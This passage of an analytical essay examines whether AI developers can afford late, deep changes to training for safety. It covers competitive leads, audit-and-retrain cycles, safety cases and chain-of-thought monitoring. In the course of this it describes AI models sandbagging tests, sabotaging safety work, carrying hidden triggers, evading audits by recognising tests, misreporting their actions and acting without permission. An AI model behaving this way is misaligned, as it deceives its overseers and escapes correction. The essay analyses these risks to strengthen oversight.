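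| Meta | Architecture, data and pretraining methods | 5 | About 9 months | Unclear | $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, only partly for this purpose |
| xAI | Staff and management | No new training method established | Unknown | Unknown | Undisclosed |

The deepest change was one of the two quickest. Google was replacing a system with one narrow task, and Schuster had a working prototype before anyone made the decision. Apple, by contrast, had to connect its assistant to many apps and to its customers' private data. The time a change takes evidently depends both on how far back in development it reaches and on how much has to work with the new part.

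In the three cases where the method changed, the old one was visibly falling short. Google's progress had slowed while small academic teams caught up. Apple had missed an expected delivery date, and Meta had released a model that few developers wanted. Managers find it easier to abandon years of work when everyone can see the problem.

Someone at each company also had the authority to stop the old work. At Google, Hughes stopped it with one email. Apple and Meta put new people in charge, who had less reason to defend what their predecessors had built. This may be why the organisational ties that economists and management researchers describe didn't hold these companies back for longer.

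All three companies could also afford to run two efforts at once. Google paid for research on neural translation while Hughes's engineers were still improving the old system, and Apple developed both versions of Siri at the same time. Meta kept a second AI unit alongside Wang's, and Fortune reported that many observers saw it as a hedge in case his failed. A company with less money would have had to stop the old work before it knew whether the new method was better.

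These cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because companies have little reason to publicise attempts that fail.

### Changing for safety is harder to justify

Google's decision was easy once the results came in, because the new system was much better at the one thing the company wanted. If Schuster's network had been easier to inspect than the old system but seven BLEU points worse, Hughes would have had no reason to suspend his team's work, and the same test would probably have ended the project.

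Google gave up some transparency when it switched to a neural network. Engineers could look up an entry in the old system's phrase table, but a neural network is, in Lewis-Kraus's description, a black box whose patterns don't always make sense to people. During development, one model suddenly began dropping every number from the sentences it translated, for no apparent reason. Google accepted the loss of transparency to get better translations, which was reasonable for a service whose mistakes are usually harmless. But the case is poor evidence that companies will switch to methods that are easier to oversee, since Google switched to one that was harder to oversee.

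Safety is also harder to measure than translation. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in one task out of every 10,000, and its developers hope that a new method will make this rarer. They test the new model on 30,000 tasks and it never exceeds its authority. If it were no safer than the old one, the chance of this result would be:

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a model that was no better would have a 5% chance of producing 30,000 perfect results. The developers also have to know which fault to look for and use tasks that resemble those in which it occurs. The models with hidden triggers in *Sleeper Agents* would pass any number of tests that left the trigger out. Google could justify its change with one month's work, but a manager who proposes a safer method may have to ask for the money long before there is comparable evidence.

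The two kinds of change also differ in cost after the rebuild. If Meta's figures are right, every model it trains by the new method will need less computing power than under the old one. A safer method might need more. After paying for the rebuild, the developer would then have to spend more on each later model or accept that it will be less capable than it could have been. Some safety measures also improve capability, but a developer can't count on this when it decides to change.

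Google, Apple and Meta also had good evidence that something better was possible. Academic systems had matched Google's translations, Meta could see what its competitors' models did, and Apple could get the technology from another company. A developer that already has the most capable models has nobody to copy if it wants to make them more capable. It could in principle adopt a safer method from a smaller and more careful developer, but no one has yet demonstrated one that works at the frontier.

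Competition also gave these companies a reason to switch methods quickly. In June 2016 Baidu, a Chinese competitor, published results much like those Google had obtained a few months earlier, and Schuster's team became more determined to launch first. But similar news would encourage a leading developer to postpone a change made for safety if the change weakened its model.

Google Translate is a partial exception to the rule that companies rebuild when they are behind. It replaced its whole system while it had hundreds of millions of users, so market success doesn't prevent a company from changing its method. But it had already lost its lead in quality by 2015. The case shows how a company with many customers behaves when it can improve its product, but gives very little evidence of what it would do if the change made the product worse.

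Apple's case comes closest to a decision made for safety. Apple held back a working product it had already shown to the public because it wasn't good enough, even though the delay was embarrassing and competitors were moving ahead. OpenAI acted similarly when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases the fault also made the product less useful, since customers don't want an assistant that is unreliable or does things they haven't authorised.

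Commercial pressure can therefore support a safety change if customers notice the fault and dislike it. It won't help with a model that behaves well until misbehaviour would benefit it, because customers have nothing to complain about until then. Some faults may even be popular. Flattery may have been one reason users wanted GPT-4o back.

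## Who has the time for a late change, and does AI labour shorten it?

When Google, Apple and Meta rebuilt their products, they were trying to catch up or to stop falling back. MIRI's argument is about a developer that is ahead and has to stay ahead, because it expects a less careful competitor to build something dangerous if it loses its lead. Such a developer can afford a late change if

time to diagnose + time to redesign + time to retrain + time to test again < lead + accepted delay

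The accepted delay is any extra time that competitors allow. They may have agreed to wait, be required to wait by law, or have stopped to repair faults of their own. All of these delays are measured in calendar time, so extra staff help only if they get the work finished sooner.

The test is too strict in assuming that the developer's capabilities don't improve during the repair, since a large company can keep part of its work going. It is too lenient when a developer needs several repairs in a row, because they all have to fit within the same lead. Repairs can also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the developer learns the result only from the final tests, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A ten-week repair with an even chance of success therefore takes twenty weeks on average.

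### A shallow change and a deep one

Suppose testers find that a nearly finished model sometimes exceeds its authority. In the shallow case, the developer traces the fault to a few training environments, corrects them and trains the model further (depth 2). In the deep case, the tendency comes from the base model, and the developer pretrains again on different data (depth 5). Every number in this table is an assumption.

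| Stage | Shallow change, in weeks | Deep change, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 1 | 6 |
| Redesign | 1 | 12 |
| Retrain | 2 | 16 |
| Test again | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 40 |

The two weeks assumed for retraining are about what the K2 Team needed for all of its post-training. The sixteen weeks in the deep case are made up of fourteen for pretraining, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months, and two for post-training. The twelve weeks of redesign leave time for small experiments to choose the new data. The total of forty weeks is close to the nine months Meta reported for its rebuild, so the assumptions are at least of the right order of magnitude.

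Starting over on different principles would take more than a hundred weeks if MIRI was right to expect multi-year delays.

### How far ahead is anyone?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4, at just over three months.

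Other comparisons give longer leads. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

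The next table sets the two examples against these leads, with no accepted delay. It takes "a few months" to mean thirteen weeks.

| Who is ahead of whom | Lead, in weeks | Six-week change | Forty-week change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top model, ahead of its successor | 7 | Fits, with 1 week left | 33 weeks too long |
| One American frontier company, ahead of the next | 13 | Fits | 27 weeks too long |
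| Closed models, ahead of open-weight ones | 17 | Fits | 23 weeks too long |
| American models, ahead of Chinese ones (average) | 30 | Fits | 10 weeks too long |
| American models, ahead of Chinese ones (widest gap) | 61 | Fits | Fits |

The shallow change fits within every lead in the table, though a single failed attempt would use up the shortest one. The deep change fits within only the widest gap between the two countries. Unless competitors also slow down, a developer that pretrains again will probably fall behind another American company before it finishes.

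However, a public ranking is a poor measure of a lead. The seven weeks are for individual models, and a company may lose nothing when its own next model takes the top place. Epoch also publishes a range of uncertainty around each score, so a small difference between two models may not be a real lead. The largest gap in the data is probably unreleased work. A ranking of released models can't show which company has better internal models, such as those in Mills's report. It also leaves out a developer's accumulated, unpublished ideas, which the introduction to Soares's list counts as part of its lead.

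Epoch's lags also look backwards. They give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, while the test needs the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. These can differ. The average gap between closed and open-weight models was 8 points on the index. If open-weight models improve by 15 points a year (an assumption), they will need

8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months

to close it, even though the measured lag is four months. A follower may also find it harder to pass a leader than to keep close behind one. If it relies on imitating the leader's published methods or learning from its outputs, it will have less to copy once the leader stops. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related point about China. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier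 much further itself.

### Pausing when competitors are close

Anthropic has written the comparison with competitors into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy once included a pledge to stop development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

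The reason for such a rule is that if a careful company stops while others are close, a less careful one will take its place. Under the rule, a developer no longer has to pause when the right-hand side of the test is small, which is when it is hardest to find time for a late change. If every company followed the same rule, none with a close competitor would ever have to pause, and each could correctly cite the others as the reason.

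The rule allows Anthropic to continue or stop, and the company has done both. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

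Amodei called Anthropic's later six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is as long as the whole shallow change in the example and almost as long as the median model's time at the top of Epoch's index. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic may extend it. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, including some who had led work on capabilities. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

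### Asking competitors to wait as well

A developer can't do much about its lead once it has found a fault, so Amodei and others have tried to increase the accepted delay instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to seriously deceive or attack anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Amodei thinks present models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

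A year would be enough for the forty-week change in the example, but Amodei doesn't propose using it to replace the current method. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four proposed uses: better operations, alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), and testing. All of these improve or examine the current method, though they might reveal that it needs replacing.

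His plan has three steps. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and governments seek an agreement with China. The evaluators matter for the time test because a company has little reason to wait unless someone can confirm that its competitor is waiting too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has given quite the access it promised, because they still want to protect their intellectual property.

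In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. In the meantime, he wants a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

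Ninety days is about thirteen weeks, which is long enough for the shallow change and about a third of the time needed for the deep one. The wait would help less than this, because competitors could keep training with their older models in the meantime. Amodei's proposal to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety could give more time, since it would hold back the competitors themselves. According to Diario TI, he doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

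Few of the others involved have agreed to wait. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

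Musk also qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not lengthen the accepted delay, because a competitor that keeps training in private catches up just as fast. Its progress would also no longer appear in the public ranking.

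### A common limit instead of a common delay

In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. In November he proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

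Such a limit would change the time test. Competitors that kept the agreement could catch up with a developer that stopped at the limit but couldn't pass it, so the developer could make even a deep change without losing its place to them. The accepted delay would last as long as the milestone took to reach, whereas a fixed wait gives every fault the same amount of time, however long its repair takes.

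Pachocki suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm. For a text of *N* tokens, this is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He named neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

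A limit on perplexity alone would have missed much of recent progress. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A company could stay within the limit in pretraining and still make its models more capable in post-training, so Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

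Companies would also have to measure it in the same way. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model scores 0.76, and another predicts the same text equally well but uses 30% more tokens (an assumed figure). The second model's score is

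0.76 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.58

It would appear to have passed Pachocki's next window without being better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but differences in the training data would remain, since a model does better on text that resembles what it has seen.

### The slowdown in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a late change of the kind MIRI had in mind. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a system called Agent-4 to do most of its AI research. Agent-4 reasons in a form people can't read, and researchers find evidence that it is misaligned. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and humanity loses control.

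In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain restricts how copies of Agent-4 communicate, investigates, and finds that Agent-4 has been working against the company. It shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models. It then builds a new series of systems that reason in English, so people can check their thinking. These systems also become superhuman, but their developers can correct them. The change takes months, and OpenBrain stays ahead of its Chinese competitor.

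The new systems need at least a different post-training (depth 3). If the unreadable reasoning came from the architecture, the change goes to depth 4 or further. For it to succeed in the time available, several things have to be true:

- The researchers notice the misalignment while they can still shut the system down, and their evidence persuades the people in charge.
- OpenBrain still has an older model that is safe enough to trust and capable enough to be useful.
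- Systems that reason in English can become about as capable as those that don't.
- The English text reflects the reasoning that determines what the systems do.
- The American government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors, so the company has to stay ahead only of China.
- AI labour shortens the research from years to months.

The scenario doesn't present this ending as a recommendation, but the ending shows how many conditions a rapid late change depends on. Its assumption about domestic competitors makes the largest difference to the time test. In the earlier table, that assumption would raise the average lead from thirteen weeks to thirty. Nothing like it happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic remained separate companies, with neither far ahead of the other.

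If Mills's sources are right about the most advanced models, the assumptions about readable reasoning have become less reliable since 2025. A developer that had to restore readable reasoning now would first need to find out why it was disappearing.

### What AI labour shortens

The scenario's last assumption, that human programmers would do the work, has changed the discussion most since Soares wrote his list in 2017. Anthropic says that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems.

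The months in Soares's list look out of date for rewriting conventional software. In July 2026, AI produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. At that speed, a developer could replace the software around a model, such as its training environments and monitoring, in far less time than any lead in the table.

A port is an unusually favourable task, though, because the old program shows what the new one should do for any input, just as an old network does in an architecture conversion. In MirrorCode, a harder test that Epoch AI developed with METR, AI systems work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the best model's score as 56% in July. A developer redesigning a system for safety often has even less guidance, because no existing system behaves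 as the new one should.

AI can also speed up experiments. Anthropic has tested how much faster its models can make the code that trains a small language model, and the speed-ups have grown with successive models. Faster code lets researchers try more designs on the same chips. AI will probably speed up a frontier run less, because specialists have already heavily optimized its code.

The most relevant evidence is an August 2026 study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. If AI can both write code and find remedies, it shortens the part of the redesign that Soares thought might need a scientific discovery. But someone had to recognise each failure before anyone could mitigate it, and many of the faults described in earlier sections went unnoticed for months. A remedy can also leave the fault in place in untested situations, as Anthropic's safety training on chat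 did.

### What it may not shorten

The length of a large training run depends on how much computation it needs and how much the available chips can do each day. Adding programmers, human or artificial, doesn't directly shorten the run. The next table recalculates the deep change with AI labour, again using assumed figures.

| Stage | Without AI labour, in weeks | With AI labour, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
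| Diagnose | 6 | 3 |
| Redesign | 12 | 4 |
| Retrain | 16 | 16 |
| Test again | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

Saving eleven weeks makes the change just short enough to fit within the average American lead over China, but not within the lead over another American company. Even if diagnosis and redesign took no time, retraining and testing would take twenty-two weeks.

AI might shorten retraining indirectly by finding more efficient methods, such as the one Meta claims to have. Developers normally use the savings to build a stronger model, but a developer that only wanted to repair its current model could use them to finish sooner. If efficiency doubled, the fourteen weeks of pretraining in the example would fall to seven. Pachocki expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But he attributes OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research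 and investment in computing, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

Testing is also difficult to shorten. A developer with enough chips can run many short tests at once, but if a fault appears only after a model has worked on something for a week, the test takes at least a week, and the developer has to repeat it after every attempted repair. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, running more of them won't help.

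Competitors have AI labour too. The time a developer can spare is roughly the capability gap between it and its nearest competitor, divided by the competitor's rate of improvement. With the gap of 8 points and the assumed rate of 15 points a year, this was 6.4 months. If AI doubled the competitor's rate, it would be 3.2 months, or about fourteen weeks, which is less than the twenty-two weeks of retraining and testing in the example. AI labour could then make a deep late change harder to fit in, even though it makes the code for the change easier to write. But the competitor also has to wait for its own training runs, so its rate of improvement probably won't rise in proportion to the labour it uses.

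Pachocki expects AI to help considerably with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough for developers to make full use of the possible acceleration in pretraining. This is one researcher's forecast, though he sees OpenAI's unpublished results and his company would gain from the acceleration.

### When the suspect does the redesign

A developer that uses AI to repair its system may have to rely on the system it no longer trusts. Ordinary checks may be enough if the fault is carelessness, but a deceptive system has a reason to leave the fault in place or pass it on to its successor. The misaligned model in Anthropic's reward hacking experiment sometimes tried to sabotage safety work.

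Soares's list contains an early version of this objection. One of his imaginary teams finds that its system could fix many of its own problems, but only if the team lets it modify itself without restriction. The changes are too extensive, fast or opaque for people to review. Limiting the system to safe changes would require a redesign, so the team would have to make one late change before it could use the system to make others.

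People could review what the system writes, but that takes back some of the time saved. Assume that a careful reviewer can check 200 lines of code an hour and works forty hours a week. For a change as large as the Bun port, the reviewing would take

535,496 ÷ 200 ÷ 40 ≈ 67 person-weeks

Thirty reviewers could review the code in a little over two weeks. A frontier company can afford that, but a capable system might write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake or spread it across several harmless-looking changes. Code review also doesn't reveal whether the system chose its experiments and reported their results honestly.

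The developer could instead use an older model from before the fault appeared, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. An older model is usually less capable, so the repair takes longer. It may also share the fault, since new models often reuse the data, graders and training environments of earlier ones. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that even this would need a limit on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

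Anthropic's 14-day wait partly addresses the problem by giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. But the wait exempts safety work, which presumably includes repairs to alignment and monitoring. The exemption makes sense if the model is trustworthy, because safety research then gets the best available help two weeks before capability research does. However, it would also let a deceptive model start immediately on the work it has most reason to sabotage.

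## What can be done early to keep a later change possible?

Early in development, a developer can arrange to notice faults sooner and to have an earlier version to return to when it finds one. Once it finds a serious fault late, it can do little about how long a training run takes or how close its competitors are.

Keeping good records is the cheapest preparation. A copy of the K2 Team's largest model, with 375 billion weights at two bytes each, fills 750 gigabytes, so a hundred copies need 75 terabytes, which is very little for a frontier company. Copies from which training can resume are several times larger because they also hold the training algorithm's running averages. The developer needs the matching data, code and environments too. OpenAI also recommends keeping transcripts of what models do during training, stored so that nobody can edit them afterwards, according to The Indian Express'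 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These records help at every depth where the developer repeats earlier work, from a rollback (depth 1) to a second pretraining run (depth 5), but the developer needs some other way to decide when to use them.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, proposes a procedure for keeping a later change possible. The essay is about early AGI systems, roughly as capable as human experts. Its author thinks that a real understanding of alignment could easily take many years and that developers can't count on being able to wait, so they should concentrate on catching misaligned models and correcting them.

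The developers start with an ordinary base model and fine-tune it by standard methods to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they audit it with many methods in parallel. For example, they look for suspicious concepts in its internal activity, or use prompts that take it out of its usual assistant role. The essay claims that half a dozen such methods, each built to the standard of a serious production effort, should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system.

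If an audit suggests that the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, the developers quickly look for an approximate cause. They might read the reinforcement learning logs, search the training data, or run the same test on a series of checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. They need to know enough to fix the cause and not just hide the first sign of it, but they don't need a full theory of what went wrong. In an easy case, they redesign one reward function or remove a batch of badly labelled data.

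Next, the developers rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again with the change. They repeat this until they find no problems in the audits, then deploy the model and monitor it. If they see a new warning sign, they start the cycle again. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they are supposed to change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

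Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking in programming tasks, and partly removed it by adjusting the fine-tuning.

The procedure covers only depths 1 to 3, because the developers rewind only the fine-tuning. The author doesn't say what they should change to if that fails, the situation that worried MIRI. The audits take staff time and computing power, and each new attempt repeats some of post-training. The author concedes that an attempt could mean discarding large parts of an expensive run, and that the plan then works only if competitors and regulators leave enough time. The plan also leaves little hope of a confident, principled argument that a system is safe. The author expects the procedure to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that roughly human-level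 AI researchers will have found more options by then.

### Retraining until the alarms stop

A developer that keeps changing the training until a model passes its audits may end up with an aligned model, or with one that has a fault the audits miss. This objection comes from the essay itself, and a simple calculation helps show how serious it is.

Suppose each attempt has a probability *a* of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and the audits miss a misaligned model with probability *q*. The chance that a model that has passed is misaligned is then

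(1 − *a*)*q* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

If six audits each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time and their failures are independent, the probability that all six miss it is 0.2⁶, or 0.0064%. If they all fail because of the same blind spot, the probability is 20%.

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Chance that a passing model is misaligned, with independent audits | The same, with a shared blind spot |
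|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 95% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because repeated failures are evidence of how often attempts produce an aligned model. If half of all attempts did, twenty failures in a row would have a probability of less than one in a million, so a developer that has failed twenty times is probably much nearer the bottom row. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the changes themselves raise *q*. Developers choose each change because they expect it to stop an alarm, and some changes may do so by making the fault harder to detect.

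According to the essay, the danger depends on how good and how varied the audits are. Developers could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without undermining the audits if they had excellent versions of every method the essay lists, but a handful of attempts could be too many if they had only two or three methods and bad luck.

The table supports the emphasis on variety, but it's hard to establish that audits are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques in general, since developers increasingly rely on layers of imperfect protection. A model that could tell when it was being tested might get past several different behavioural audits. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests checking for such weaknesses by having researchers who know all the audits build a misaligned model to evade them. A successful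 evasion shows the developer what to improve, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety, because researchers can build only a small fraction of the possible misaligned models.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking produced a clear case of the problem, a model that passed the tests in chat but was still misaligned in agentic tasks. Anthropic noticed because it also had another kind of test, as one would expect from the essay's reply.

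GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to redo post-training with new reinforcement learning runs on the same base model. The tests evidently detected these faults, but if OpenAI now adjusts the training with the same tests in mind, a good score from the next model will be weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been the first time.

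Current tests may be unable to detect some faults. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, the company would probably not catch the model if it covertly underperformed in tests. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was doing this on safety tasks it disliked. That is a suspicion, but if the system card is right, *q* is close to 1 for this fault.

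The same difficulty affects good results. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol. This could reflect better alignment or greater skill at avoiding flags. OpenAI credits improvements throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A developer can make changes that deep when it builds a successor, but the bumpers procedure doesn't include them.

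Mowshowitz accepts that developers can make progress by repeated correction if they use it to find the underlying problem. If they only patch each new symptom, he writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, they are "sitting on a time bomb". The bumpers essay also recommends that developers treat causes, but it allows them to act on a quick, approximate diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, they may be patching symptoms without knowing it.

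### Safety cases before training continues

Under the bumpers procedure, training continues until someone finds a problem, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue for safety before proceeding. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning.

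On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case has to cover the training, how the model is contained and how its behaviour is monitored. Under the guidelines, developers should repair environments that reward cheating, keep the chain of thought away from automated graders, and measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express reports that this last measurement should have thresholds that block further progress.

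Someone from another team then writes a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that relied on it. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

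The guidelines require an investigation into how any serious case of misalignment arose. Researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with one element removed, or by rerunning the model under changed conditions. They report their progress inside the company, and employees can apply to see the original transcripts. After the investigation, the company publishes its conclusions and the changes it is making. It must tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

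Later changes would be much easier if developers kept a record of how each model is used. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to identify everything a misaligned model was used for, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence. OpenAI had no quick way to do this when the goblin habit entered the data for GPT-5.5. A record would help even with a second pretraining run, because it would show which data to leave out. It has to start before anyone suspects the model, because reconstructing years of reuse could be very difficult.

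Apart from that, the guidelines mainly help at depths 1 to 3. They call for the ability to roll back, but they cover only reinforcement learning, and the developer has usually settled the architecture and finished pretraining by the time it writes the safety case. A similar review before pretraining could catch deeper mistakes while they were still easy to correct, though it would have less evidence because there would be no model to test.

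The main drawback is delay. In November, OpenAI wrote that safety cases and its other new requirements slowed its releases. Pauses are less disruptive if research on the fault can continue. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure environments in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

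Later in the year, OpenAI introduced a central system, the Control Room, to enforce some of the rules. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. Before the model produces an answer, its software requests permission from the Control Room. Staff or an automated monitor can stop a task within 35 seconds, and if the Control Room fails, it blocks all requests.

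A well-enforced safety case can still be wrong. In October, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't have. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the argument that current models aren't misaligned "almost works". He is fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he can't rule out that some unusual context will make a model act out of character and do damage.

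Outside assessors may be able to test whether repeated correction has taught models to evade detection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of OpenAI's interventions. One claim they will assess is that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards. The training history might let them settle this, which they couldn't do from a finished model's behaviour.

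### Reasoning that people can still read

All these procedures work better if people can read a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" and asks developers to consider monitorability when choosing training methods and checkpoints. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the request came partly from inside the companies that would have to follow it.

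Suppose that in the last month of training, a model's score on programming tasks rises from 77% to 80%, but the share of its misbehaviour that a monitor catches falls from 90% to 60%, which quadruples the share it misses. A developer that looks only at capability will release the final checkpoint, while one that also weighs monitorability may release the checkpoint from a month earlier and accept the lower score.

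*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that developers could lose readable reasoning by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or by adopting latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in internal numbers instead of words. If a reward caused the loss, new post-training might be enough to restore readable reasoning (depth 2 or 3). If the model had been built around latent reasoning, the developer would have to convert the architecture or pretrain again (depth 4 or 5). So monitorability matters most as a criterion when the developer chooses the architecture, although only small experimental models exist at that point.

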